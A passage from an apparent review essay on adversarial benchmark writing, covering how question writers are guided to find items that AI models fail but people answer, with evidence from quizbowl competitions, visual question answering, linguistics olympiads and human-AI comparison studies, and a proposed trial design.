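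Live output also left the winning team with at least one bad reference answer. Their passage says that the composer Aaron Copland was excited to be close to the music of Ravel, Roussel, Satie and the group Les Six, and that Webern, Berg and Bartók "also impressed him". The question asks which nine composers he was excited to be close to. Ravel, Roussel, Satie and the six members of Les Six make nine, but the reference answer also includes Webern, Berg and Bartók. The model failed because it named only three composers, but a correct answer would not have matched the reference either.

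Writers can also learn lessons that apply to only one model. Romero Diaz and colleagues, for example, exploited their target model's preference for short answers, which they attributed to how it had been trained and scored. They also thought many of their successful questions were unnatural, and suggested that interfaces should show a naturalness score as well. Even questions that defeat several models at first can become easier for later ones. Sung and colleagues found that, of four datasets, the quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* gave people the largest advantage when scored with a 2020 model, but that this advantage had fallen sharply by 2024.

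Showing writers answers from a randomly chosen model for each question, as Chiu and colleagues recommend, makes it harder for them to rely on one model's quirks. Organisers can also keep one model hidden from writers and test it on the first draft and final version of every question. If only the models the writers saw do worse on the final version, the writers have probably found a quirk of those models. If the hidden model does worse too, people still need to answer both versions, because an edit that makes a question unclear will cause every model to fail.

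## Telling writers how models and people answer differently

Writers using a live display learn only about the models behind it, and only after they have drafted a question. Organisers can also explain in advance how models differ from people. Such guidance has ranged from one paragraph about an imaginary robot to several pages of worked examples.

### The "smart robot"

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected about 760,000 questions on photographs and cartoon scenes. No model took part in the writing, but the instructions told crowdworkers, "We have built a smart robot. It understands a lot about images." The robot could supposedly name and locate every object, recognise the scene, read people's expressions and poses, and identify colours and textures. Writers had to stump it with a question that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer.

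In a pilot, Agrawal and colleagues asked people for questions that a toddler, an alien or a smart robot would have trouble answering. They found that the robot version produced the most interesting and diverse questions. This is the closest to a direct test of guidance, because the versions apparently differed only in the imagined answerer. But for the pilot, they don't report any numbers, how they assigned the writers or how they judged the questions. They were also looking for interesting and varied questions, not valid or difficult ones.

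Many writers in the main collection seem to have ignored the description. About 9% of the questions began with "what color", although the description said the robot could recognise colours. When ten people judged whether a question required common sense, six or more said yes for only 18% of the questions.

Ignoring the description did little harm, because it was wrong about real models:

| Question begins | Share of questions | Accuracy of a 2015 model | Accuracy of people |
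|---|---|---|---|
| "What color" | 9.0% | 43.5% | 86.1% |
| "How many" | 10.3% | 40.3% | 86.3% |
| "Is there" | 3.6% | 86.4% | 96.4% |

A writer who trusted the description would have avoided colours, where real models were weak.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* later replaced the imaginary robot with a real model. Writers often asked this model about printed words in the picture, which tests reading, an ability the robot's description doesn't mention. A model that could read text scored 33.5% on the resulting questions, while every model that couldn't scored below 29%. People did better on these questions than on ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the questions may have been more specific because writers had to decide whether the model's answer was definitely wrong, which writers facing an imaginary robot never have to do.

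### QANTA's written advice

QANTA, short for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity", is the University of Maryland project that runs quizbowl competitions between people and computers. Its fullest guide for writers is *how to stump a computer*, which it used for its 2023 competition. The guide's advice about models is only a short list, which recommends questions that are paraphrased, need several steps of reasoning, require common sense or specialist knowledge, contain mathematics, or mix languages.

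Most of the guide is about being fair to people, and its examples of bad questions come from a German board game. The answer to "Where are the Virunga Volcanoes?" could be Africa, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or all three countries that the range crosses. The official answer to "What color are Flamingo's feathers?" is pink, but flamingos hatch white. Questions like these can produce false successes.

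QANTA's *Adversarial Writing FAQ* says that questions about dates tend to favour the computer, because people remember few dates beyond those of famous events such as Pearl Harbor. Such questions are also easy to get wrong, because battles last for days and calendars differ.

Writers also had to avoid rare answers, choosing only those that had come up three times in mainstream quizbowl tournaments. A model that fails a question about William W. Belknap may lack information about him. QANTA suggests asking about President Grant instead, with clues about the members of his cabinet. A model that then fails has presumably misunderstood the question. This rule suits a test of language understanding, but in a test of factual knowledge it would remove the failures that the test is meant to find.

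*how to stump a computer* also gives a useful test for vagueness, which is whether someone with perfect knowledge could quickly confirm the answer. In one example, the intended answer is *The Diplomat*, and the clues are that the series stars a man who once played an SS officer and a woman who once played a spy. Even someone who had seen every relevant programme would have to rule out many other pairs of actors. The improved version describes particular killings by the SS officer and the spy. It still takes deep knowledge to answer, but anyone with that knowledge can confirm the answer at once.

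Vague clues also help computers, because a computer can search many combinations far more easily than a person can. If each of *L* clues fits *C* candidates, there are *C*^*L* combinations to check. (The guide has the two letters the wrong way round.) For example, two clues that each fit 30 actors leave 900 pairs.

QANTA has since condensed much of this into *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question*, which adds advice on questions with pictures. Writers should crop, redraw or otherwise alter a famous image, because models may have seen the original. Neither the text nor the image alone should be enough to answer the question. For the 2026 tournament, which included questions with pictures, QANTA asked writers to prefer clues that need reasoning, visual interpretation or cultural knowledge.

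### Items built around each side's strengths

In June 2025 QANTA ran two tournaments in which people and AI systems played on the same teams. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, describe 24 games with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. The question writers were to make people and AI systems need each other. Gor and colleagues expected people to struggle with precise recall and with linking distant subjects, and AI systems with cultural reasoning and indirect references.

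The clearest results come from the "bonus" questions, for which each team agreed on an answer before seeing its AI teammates' suggestions. The people's first answers were correct 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was correct 59.4% of the time. Gor and colleagues called a question harder for one side if the other side's accuracy was more than 20 points higher:

| Type of question | Share |
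|---|---|
| Harder for people | 45% |
| About equally hard | 26% |
| Hard for both | 18% |
| Harder for AI | 11% |

Four times as many questions favoured the AI systems as favoured the people. The classification of any single question is unreliable, because the teams gave only 1,440 answers across 420 questions, an average of about 3.4 each. The overall advantage for the AI systems is much more reliable.

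The organisers misjudged some of the topics they expected to be hard for computers. Their invitation to players, published in *2025 human teams*, listed themes "specially designed to stump computers", including music, spatial reasoning, military history and world literature. According to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, the music and spatial reasoning sets were among the three most adversarial. In one music question, AI systems confidently guessed Liszt or Chopin when the answer was Clara Schumann, while the human players often waited for more clues. But Gor and colleagues name literature and military history as topics where the AI systems excelled.

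Writers may also have differed in skill, so a set's success may not depend only on its theme. QANTA encouraged them to test their drafts on a live model, and no comparison group wrote without the advice. The tournaments therefore don't show whether the advice made the questions better or worse.

### The argument for guidance

The case for telling writers about these differences rests on four premises:

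1. Writers have a wrong picture of how models answer.
2. Guidance corrects that picture.
3. Writers can use the corrected picture to write items that models fail.
4. Those items remain fair to people.

Guidance could still help if some of these were false. A list of techniques might give writers ideas without changing what they believe about models, as the pivots for the hate-speech detector may have done. But the usual reason for explaining models to writers, instead of just giving them rules, depends on all four being true.

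### How well people predict models

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked 88 crowdworkers to predict whether a model would correctly answer questions about pictures. The crowdworkers knew only that it was an AI trained for this task. Their predictions were right 59.9% of the time, slightly below the 61.5% they would have reached by always predicting success. When the model's successes and failures are weighted equally, their accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

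They were also too optimistic about the model. They expected it to answer 75% of the questions correctly and thought it would be good at counting, which was one of its weaknesses. A writer who believed the model was good at counting wouldn't bother to ask it to count anything.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form beliefs about what a language model can answer. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, a small language model could predict the changes from the text of the questions.

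Real models don't always follow the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who sees it succeed at the first will expect it to succeed at the second. In their evaluation, people drew overconfident conclusions about the largest models after brief interactions. The participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models and weren't writing test items, but a writer who generalises in the same way would leave some weaknesses untested.

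Specialists can also overestimate how hard something will be for a model. For the shared task at a 2022 workshop on adversarial data collection, Kovatchev and colleagues listed dozens of linguistic features and types of reasoning that they expected to trouble a reading-comprehension model. These included negation, relative clauses and questions about what one person believes about another. In the pilot, the model handled many of them surprisingly well. The QANTA organisers who expected computers to struggle with military history made a similar mistake.

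Good evidence shows that writers often misjudge models, but not all in the same direction. Telling writers that models are weaker than they seem would help the crowdworkers but mislead the specialists. To be useful, guidance has to name particular strengths and weaknesses, and guidance that specific is easier to get wrong.

### Whether the picture can be corrected

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to predict the model. Each participant saw a single question, such as "What time is it?", paired with 100 pictures. For the first 50, some participants found out right after each prediction whether it was correct. Everyone then made 50 more predictions without feedback.

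| Training | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Feedback on 50 examples | 75.8% | 51.1% |

These are large gains, although the comparison involved only 28 people. Some of the gain in predicting success or failure may come from learning which questions the model usually gets wrong. If it nearly always gets "What time is it?" wrong, someone can score well by always predicting failure, without knowing why it fails. The exact-answer task is better evidence of learning, because always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have scored only 31.4%. Participants discovered, for instance, that the model answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" instead of clock times.

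Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave some participants explanations from inside the model, showing them either how confident it was in its top five answers or which parts of the picture it relied on. Neither group did significantly better than people who had only received feedback on examples, and some did worse. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

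A further experiment is closer to written guidance because it grouped examples to show participants the model's patterns. They trained on groups of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer. During training, they identified that answer correctly 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% with single pictures. But when they later predicted answers for single pictures, they scored only 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for people who had trained on single pictures. This suggests that a clear summary of patterns in the model's answers can prepare people less well for individual cases than practice does, though the experiment had only two participants for each of seven questions.

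The 2025 tournaments offer newer evidence from people who played with AI systems for several rounds. Before or between questions, a team could "mute" an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained points this way, and those eight achieved 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed. Teams also muted more on music and spatial reasoning, where the systems were weaker. Their timing was poor, however, with 73% of the mutings coming too late and 18% too early. (Gor and colleagues also report that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. That can't be right if the early ones were early by an average of 9.8 questions, as they state, because those would shift the overall average by less than two.)

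When two AI teammates disagreed, the share of teams choosing the correct one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But the teams could see both answers and explanations, whereas a writer has to predict a failure before it happens. The teams also relied on some poor cues, such as whether an explanation contained quotation marks, which was a good predictor of which AI they would trust but a weak predictor of whether its answer was correct.

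All these people learned from a model's behaviour, mostly by seeing the result of one case after another, and none learned from a written description. The evidence therefore supports giving writers a short prediction exercise more than it supports giving them a page to read. Vafa and colleagues found that belief changes are predictable, so organisers could choose exercises by looking for pairs of questions where most people draw the wrong conclusion.

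### Whether writers can act on it

Predicting that a model will fail a given question is easier than inventing a new question that it will fail. QANTA's experience shows how advice on inventing questions can be misunderstood. In *how to stump a computer*, a teacher describes asking students for questions that computers couldn't answer. Many of their questions were so vague that people couldn't answer them either. After the teacher explained that an answer must be easy to confirm, the students made their questions more specific by adding more vague clues. They understood that the answer should be unique, but not that it should take little work to check.

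In the 2023 competition, 57% of the trivia writers' questions were acceptable, compared with 38% of the students'. Both groups could presumably read QANTA's advice, so written advice may not make up for a lack of experience.

In the 2022 shared task, specialists had time to turn a general account into specific strategies. Kovatchev and colleagues ran a pilot to measure how often the model failed under each strategy and how often a passage allowed it. For their official questions they kept the most promising strategies, including misleading names, arithmetic, the order of events, and sorting through lists. They skipped passages that didn't suit any of these, since a question that plays on competing names, for example, needs a passage with several names. They usually spent five to ten minutes on each passage.

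Kovatchev and colleagues recorded 62 successes in 100 questions. The other specialist team, Romero Diaz and colleagues, recorded 47, two of which they considered mistakes. The better result can't be credited to the list of strategies, because Kovatchev and colleagues also had a much larger group, with up to about ten people in a session. Romero Diaz and colleagues also developed their own strategies as they worked, such as phrasing a question the way a five-year-old would. Neither team had a comparison group that wrote without a list.

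Skilled writers can therefore plausibly act on guidance if they can test each technique before relying on it. It is unknown whether crowdworkers could do the same after a few minutes of reading.

### Whether the items stay fair to people

Advice about models' weaknesses can conflict with advice about fairness. Kovatchev and colleagues recommend "garden path" questions, which lead the reader to expect one meaning but have another. One of their examples is "Who is the director of the movie directing?" *how to stump a computer* warns against a similar trick, which it calls a "swerve". For example, a question describes Otto von Bismarck at length, so players expect to name him, and then asks which US state's capital shares his name.

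Each piece of advice may be right for its own setting. Quizbowl players answer against the clock, so a late change of direction penalises those who worked out the clues early. Someone answering a reading-comprehension question can go back and reread it. But Kovatchev and colleagues collected no data from people to check their expectation that readers would find many of their questions difficult at first but manage them given enough time.

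One of their own examples suggests they should have. The passage describes wide belts of dust around stars, with radii over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The question asks how to classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. The model answered "narrow", and the reference answer is "wide". The size does point to a wide belt, but the passage mentions sharp boundaries only for narrow ones. A careful reader could reasonably say that the belt fits neither description.

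The tournament writers had expert knowledge of quizbowl, received advice on fairness and could test drafts on a model, yet their finished questions were more often hard for people than for AI systems. The questions weren't necessarily unfair, since a clear question can be difficult. But writers who aim at a model's weaknesses can't assume that people will find the questions easy.

Items that are each fair can also add up to an unbalanced test. In a keynote talk summarised in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University argued that adversarial collection can give some features of language far more weight than they have in the task the test is meant to represent. He added that it can change the ranking of models arbitrarily, to the disadvantage of those that resemble the current best. Guidance could make the imbalance worse. If a thousand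 writers read the same advice to include arithmetic, a reading test may become an arithmetic test. Organisers could limit this by giving different writers different parts of the advice.

### A trial that varies only the guidance

None of the studies described so far randomly assigned writers to be told or not told how models and people differ, then measured the validity and difficulty of their items. The "smart robot" pilot came closest, but all of its writers were imagining some answerer. Such a trial would be fairly simple to run.

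1. **Assign the writers.** Randomly divide writers into four groups, so that half receive the guidance and half of each of those halves later receive feedback. Give everyone the same rules for a fair question, the same pay and the same screen. Those without guidance read something equally long but irrelevant, so that extra reading time can't explain a difference.
2. **Test their beliefs.** After the reading, ask every writer to predict whether models and people will answer a set of existing questions correctly, without telling them the results. This shows whether the guidance has corrected their picture.
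3. **Collect two batches.** Each writer composes ten items. The feedback groups then learn which of their items were invalid or too easy, and everyone composes ten more. Nobody loses their place for poor work.
4. **Judge the items blind.** Mix all the items together and remove any sign of their group. Validators answer each one before seeing the reference answer. Other people supply the human accuracy, and models that played no part in preparing the guidance supply the model accuracy.

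The first batch shows what guidance does by itself, since nobody has had feedback yet. The second shows whether feedback adds to the effect of guidance or makes guidance unnecessary. Blind judging matters because a validator who knows the guidance might be too lenient with an item that follows it. The researchers should also count every item written, including the invalid ones, so that a group can't look better because more of its bad items were removed.

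The number of writers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that guidance could raise the share of valid items from the students' 38% to the trivia writers' 57%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of independent items needed on each side is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average. This gives about 107 items with guidance and 107 without.

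Items by the same writer aren't independent, however, because a careless writer tends to produce several bad ones. If each writer supplies *m* items and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the researchers must multiply the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 items per writer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the trial needs about 310 items, or 16 writers, on each side.

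That is probably too optimistic, because a page of guidance is unlikely to help a writer as much as years of writing trivia. The next table adds two smaller effects. In the last row, a success is an item that only machines get wrong, which was true of about 18% of the questions written for the 2023 competition.

| Change to detect | Independent items per side | Items per side, at 20 per writer | Writers per side |
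|---|---|---|---|
| Valid items, from 38% to 57% | 107 | 310 | 16 |
| Valid items, from 38% to 48% | 384 | 1,112 | 56 |
| Items that defeat only machines, from 18% to 28% | 277 | 803 | 41 |

Asking each writer for more items reduces the number of writers needed only up to a point. Even with unlimited items from each writer, detecting the 19-point difference would take at least 11 writers on each side. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the trial would need 36 writers on each side at 20 items each.

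These numbers are for comparing all the writers who had guidance with all those who didn't. To find out whether guidance works better with feedback than without it, researchers would need about four times as many writers to detect a difference of the same size. A first trial could reasonably be just large enough to test the overall effect of guidance, with 16 to 56 writers in each group, depending on the smallest effect worth having.

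## Whether the described differences are accurate and how long they last

Even a well-designed trial would show little about the value of guidance if the guidance described models wrongly. QANTA's organisers expected military history to be hard for computers, but AI systems did well at it. Organisers can avoid some of these mistakes by starting from studies in which people and models answered the same questions.

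### Which quiz questions suited people in 2024

*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared 155 quizbowl players with about 70 AI systems, from simple search programs to GPT-4 Turbo. The players' answers came from a quizbowl website's logs. The researchers made 3,042 entries from the questions, one with a question's first clue, another with its first two, and so on. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers pooled many of them into groups that "voted" on each answer.

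Their method, CAIMIRA, extends item response theory by giving each answerer several skills instead of one. The probability of a correct answer is

*p* = σ(Σₖ *r*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *d*ₖ)),

where *s*ₖ is the answerer's skill of type *k*, *d*ₖ is the question's difficulty for that skill, and *r*ₖ is how relevant the skill is to the question. The relevances add up to 1. Suppose a person has skills of 2 with indirect clues and 0 with history, a model has the reverse, and all difficulties are zero. On a question that is 80% about indirect clues, the person succeeds with probability 0.83 and the model with 0.60. On one that is 80% about history, the figures swap. With a single skill, as in AdvScore, the same side would be ahead on both.

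CAIMIRA found five skills, which the researchers named by looking at the questions that depended on each:

- **Indirect clues.** The question describes events or characters, often fictional, without naming anything. People did best here.
- **History and events.** The clues connect particular people, places and events. Large language models often beat people.
- **Scientific facts.** Both people and large models did well.
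- **Cultural records.** These questions ask who wrote, painted or led something well known, and were fairly easy for everyone.
- **Complex wording about popular events.** Search programs found the right documents, but smaller models without search struggled.

People's lead over the models on indirect clues may be partly due to the scoring. If a player answered correctly after the fourth clue, the researchers recorded nothing for the first three, although the player had probably waited because they didn't yet know. A wrong answer counted as wrong for all the earlier clues too. Human accuracy on the earliest clues therefore leaves out many people who didn't know yet, while the models had to answer every entry. The hardest indirect questions mostly had only one clue. The models may have had an advantage too, because the quiz questions had been public since 2011 and Gor and colleagues couldn't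 rule out that models had seen them in training.

### The same questions with different models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much broader comparison, with 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 human raters. Three people answered each item without help, and the comparison used their most common answer. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

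People scored 62.5% overall and Sonnet 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. These shares would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose only datasets where a screening model scored below 70%.

They also tested two smaller models. The next table gives accuracy on five of the datasets, with the GPT-5.4-mini column calculated from published differences:

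| Task | People | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that a web search can find | 80.4% | 7.9% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 81.2% |
| Customs in different cultures | 71.0% | 61.5% | 78.7% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Whether a household robot should refuse a task | 84.7% | 76.9% | 80.6% | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.9% | 36.9% | 35.3% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
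| When to treat groups of people differently | 37.9% | 48.3% | 68.9% | 72.4% | 84.5% |

Telling writers that people are better at looking up facts would have been accurate for Qwen, which people outscored by more than 70 points, but not for the other three models. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web for these questions, so the accuracy of such a description depends on a model's tools as well as on which model it is. On questions about customs, people scored higher than two of the models and lower than the other two.

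People outperformed all four models on only two of these tasks. One of the two, judging deception, would be a poor basis for test items. People judged it correctly less than half the time, so they would fail many of the items too.

The robot task is more promising, but people's advantage over the models is on unsafe tasks, so it is narrower than the overall scores suggest. Where the instructions named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right in 15 of their 16 disagreements, because people refused too often. Against Gemini, people were right in 20 of 28 disagreements about unsafe tasks, but disagreements about safe tasks split almost evenly. Useful advice would therefore be to write about unsafe household tasks.

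A pattern can also come from a dataset's format. In the questions about customs, people and models marked each of several statements true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one statement true, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where one side was right. But 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement, so Sonnet often erred simply by marking too many. A writer could wrongly conclude from this pattern that Sonnet misunderstood the cultures involved.

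### Written rules applied to new questions

Shi and colleagues also came close to testing a page of guidance. In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Shi and colleagues turned patterns from that study into written rules and asked GPT-5.4-mini to decide, from the question alone, whether it or a person should answer.

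The rules sent five kinds of question to people:

- facts about named people, places or works that anyone could look up
- conversations that might involve social manipulation
- signs of everyday fraud
- slow, mechanical procedures such as counting characters
- judgements that depend on shared culture, such as what is funny

Across the eight datasets, following the rules gave an average accuracy 1.1 points lower than letting GPT-5.4-mini answer everything, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was also 15 points below what perfect choices between people and the model would have achieved. The rules raised accuracy by 4.6 points on deceptive messages but lowered it by 6.9 points on customs. They assigned 98% of the web-search questions to people, who were no better at them than the model.

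Some of the failure came from applying the rules, not from the rules themselves. GPT-5.4-mini had to distinguish mechanical procedures, which favoured people, from formal logic, which favoured AI. When the researchers added eight worked examples to the instructions, the model changed its decision on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. The examples illustrated only two of the five kinds of question that were supposed to favour people, and none showed a mechanical procedure.

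Choosing who should answer an existing question is easier in some ways than writing a new one, and harder in others. A writer can ignore a rule that doesn't suit the material and can test a draft on a model. But even a few months after the earlier study, writers given the same rules would have started with some wrong ideas.

### Difficulty that people and models share

If the same things are hard for people and models, making an item harder won't necessarily widen the gap between them. Two other studies from 2026 measured this overlap.

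*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) used the five individual problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The olympiad's jury graded 255 contestants and five AI systems: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a combination of four mid-sized open models, and two entries that had to run on very limited hardware.

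The jury awards marks for many separate criteria, such as answering one part or stating one grammatical rule. Criteria that fewer contestants met were usually also met by fewer AI systems, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The overlap is substantial but leaves room for real differences. People did relatively better on Iquito sentences, and the AI systems on Komnzo verbs. The correlation is a rough estimate because, with only five systems, each criterion could have just six levels of difficulty for AI, and the two weakest systems earned hardly any marks.

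The jurors noticed that people tended to find one compact explanation for all the data, whereas the models often reasoned separately about each part. This could be a useful hint for writers, but Sánchez and colleagues had asked the models for a separate explanation of each part, which may have encouraged them to reason that way.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, studied computer code that had been deliberately made confusing. They used answers from 50 undergraduates who had predicted the output of 20 short functions, each in five versions, and gave the same tasks to seven small models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the four models trained to reason step by step, the correlation between what was difficult for the model and what was difficult for humans was 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three, it was close to zero. A high correlation doesn't imply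 skill, since the model with the highest correlation got only about 4% of the answers right.

Advising writers to use misleading variable names would be worth trying, but the study by Le and colleagues doesn't establish that it works. When misleading names replaced the original ones, the best model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 51.8% and the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40.5% to 55.6%, which is the pattern writers want. But the students' percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors, so the rise could easily be chance. Le and colleagues also didn't test any model close to the strongest of 2026.

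### How advice goes out of date

Earlier studies, some from 2025, consistently found leading models weak at linguistics problems, so it was reasonable to tell writers this. The olympiad result made that advice outdated. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the 70.0 required for a gold medal, and would have placed fourth. Which problem was hardest for AI also depended on the model. None of the ten best entries on limited hardware got any part of the Iquito problem exactly right, but for the larger models Iquito was moderately difficult and Yélî Dnye was hardest.

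Sung and colleagues followed four datasets over a longer period, using AdvScore, their measure of how far skilled people outperform skilled models. They started with one search system from 2020 and added newer models each year, including GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. TrickMe's score fell sharply and AdvQA's fell least, while models have outperformed people on FM2 and Bamboogle since 2022.

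Sung and colleagues suggest that Bamboogle declined because its simple questions all relied on one tactic, combining two facts. This explanation is plausible and is a reason not to build a whole test around one piece of advice.

AdvQA's durability is less impressive than it looks. Its writers worked in spring 2023 and saw live results from DPR, the search system that represents 2020 in the series, so they could remove whatever made a question easy for it. The models for 2021 and 2022 also existed before the questions, so we can judge how the questions aged only from the later models. The series ends with models from 2024, so it can't show how difficult any of the four datasets would be for models from 2026.

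Advice can be out of date for one model while it still holds for others. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked seven models to count how often a character appeared in a short passage. OpenAI's o1 succeeded on all 20 passages, with five tries at each, but the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on only 30%. "Models can't count letters" was good advice for the other six models but false for o1. However, o1 failed more than 60% of the time when it had to count several words in much longer passages. Advice could have captured this weakness by giving the text length at which failures began.

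Malek and colleagues also found a weakness with a more specific cause. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers to make each one trivial. In one puzzle, two chameleons of different colours both change to the third colour when they meet, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. The original has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and the answer is no. The changed version has 15 purple and 15 yellow, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon.

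Models that solved the original puzzles often failed the trivial versions, sometimes by repeating the reasoning for the original. They did better when the same easy problem was about football fans, which suggests that they had memorised the famous puzzle. Writers can use this explanation to create new items, and organisers can check whether it still holds by giving a new model both versions. The results are from 2025, so anyone relying on them should run that check first.

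### Why a model's written reasoning is a poor source

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, this reasoning helped researchers find and repair a faulty item. But readers can easily misunderstand how one step led to the next, so guidance based on the reasoning may be inaccurate.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this on school mathematics problems with two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They removed one sentence from the model's reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people the original reasoning and four earlier sentences from it, only one of which had influenced the later sentence, and asked them which one it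 was.

In one problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model later wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters," which depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model began to plan its next step instead. Removing a more obvious candidate, the earlier sentence that repeats the problem's figures, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read them in the problem itself.

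Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

The study is a limited guide for item writers because the models solved all the problems correctly, so nobody had to explain a failure, and because a sentence can change what comes next without changing the final answer. People may be better at spotting the step where a calculation goes wrong. Even so, a reader's explanation of why a model failed should count as a guess until someone changes the suspected cause and runs the model again. Levy and colleagues used essentially this method to find which sentences mattered.

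### What a guidance document would need

A useful entry would describe a result that someone can check. Instead of saying that models lack common sense about safety, it could say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted many unsafe household tasks that people refused in a comparison from summer 2026. It would need:

- the exact model, its settings and its tools, especially web search
- the date of the test and the number of items
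- the accuracy of both people and the model, and who the people were
- an item the model failed, a similar one it answered correctly, and the difference that seems to matter

The last of these, the similar item, would help with the kind of confusion GPT-5.4-mini had between procedures and logic, because it shows the writer where the weakness ends.

Organisers would also have to retest each entry between rounds, and whenever they changed the target model. This needn't take many questions. Suppose an entry describes a type of question that the old model failed 40% of the time. The organisers give the new model 20 fresh questions of that type and drop the entry if it fails four or fewer. If the weakness is unchanged, they will wrongly drop the entry about 5% of the time. If the failure rate has fallen to 10%, they will keep the entry only 4% of the time. A smaller improvement is harder to detect.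 If the rate has fallen only to 25%, they will keep the entry 59% of the time.

The questions have to be new, because a model may have trained on published examples. People also need to answer them first, to catch wrong reference answers. If two of the 20 reference answers are wrong, a model that fails 10% of sound questions will appear to fail about 19%, which could keep an entry in the document after it has stopped being true.

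The writers' own work can supply some of these questions. If writers record which piece of advice they used for each draft, organisers can compare the model's failure rate for each piece of advice after every round. They would also have to keep the unsuccessful drafts, because every piece of advice will seem to work if they keep only the items the model got wrong.
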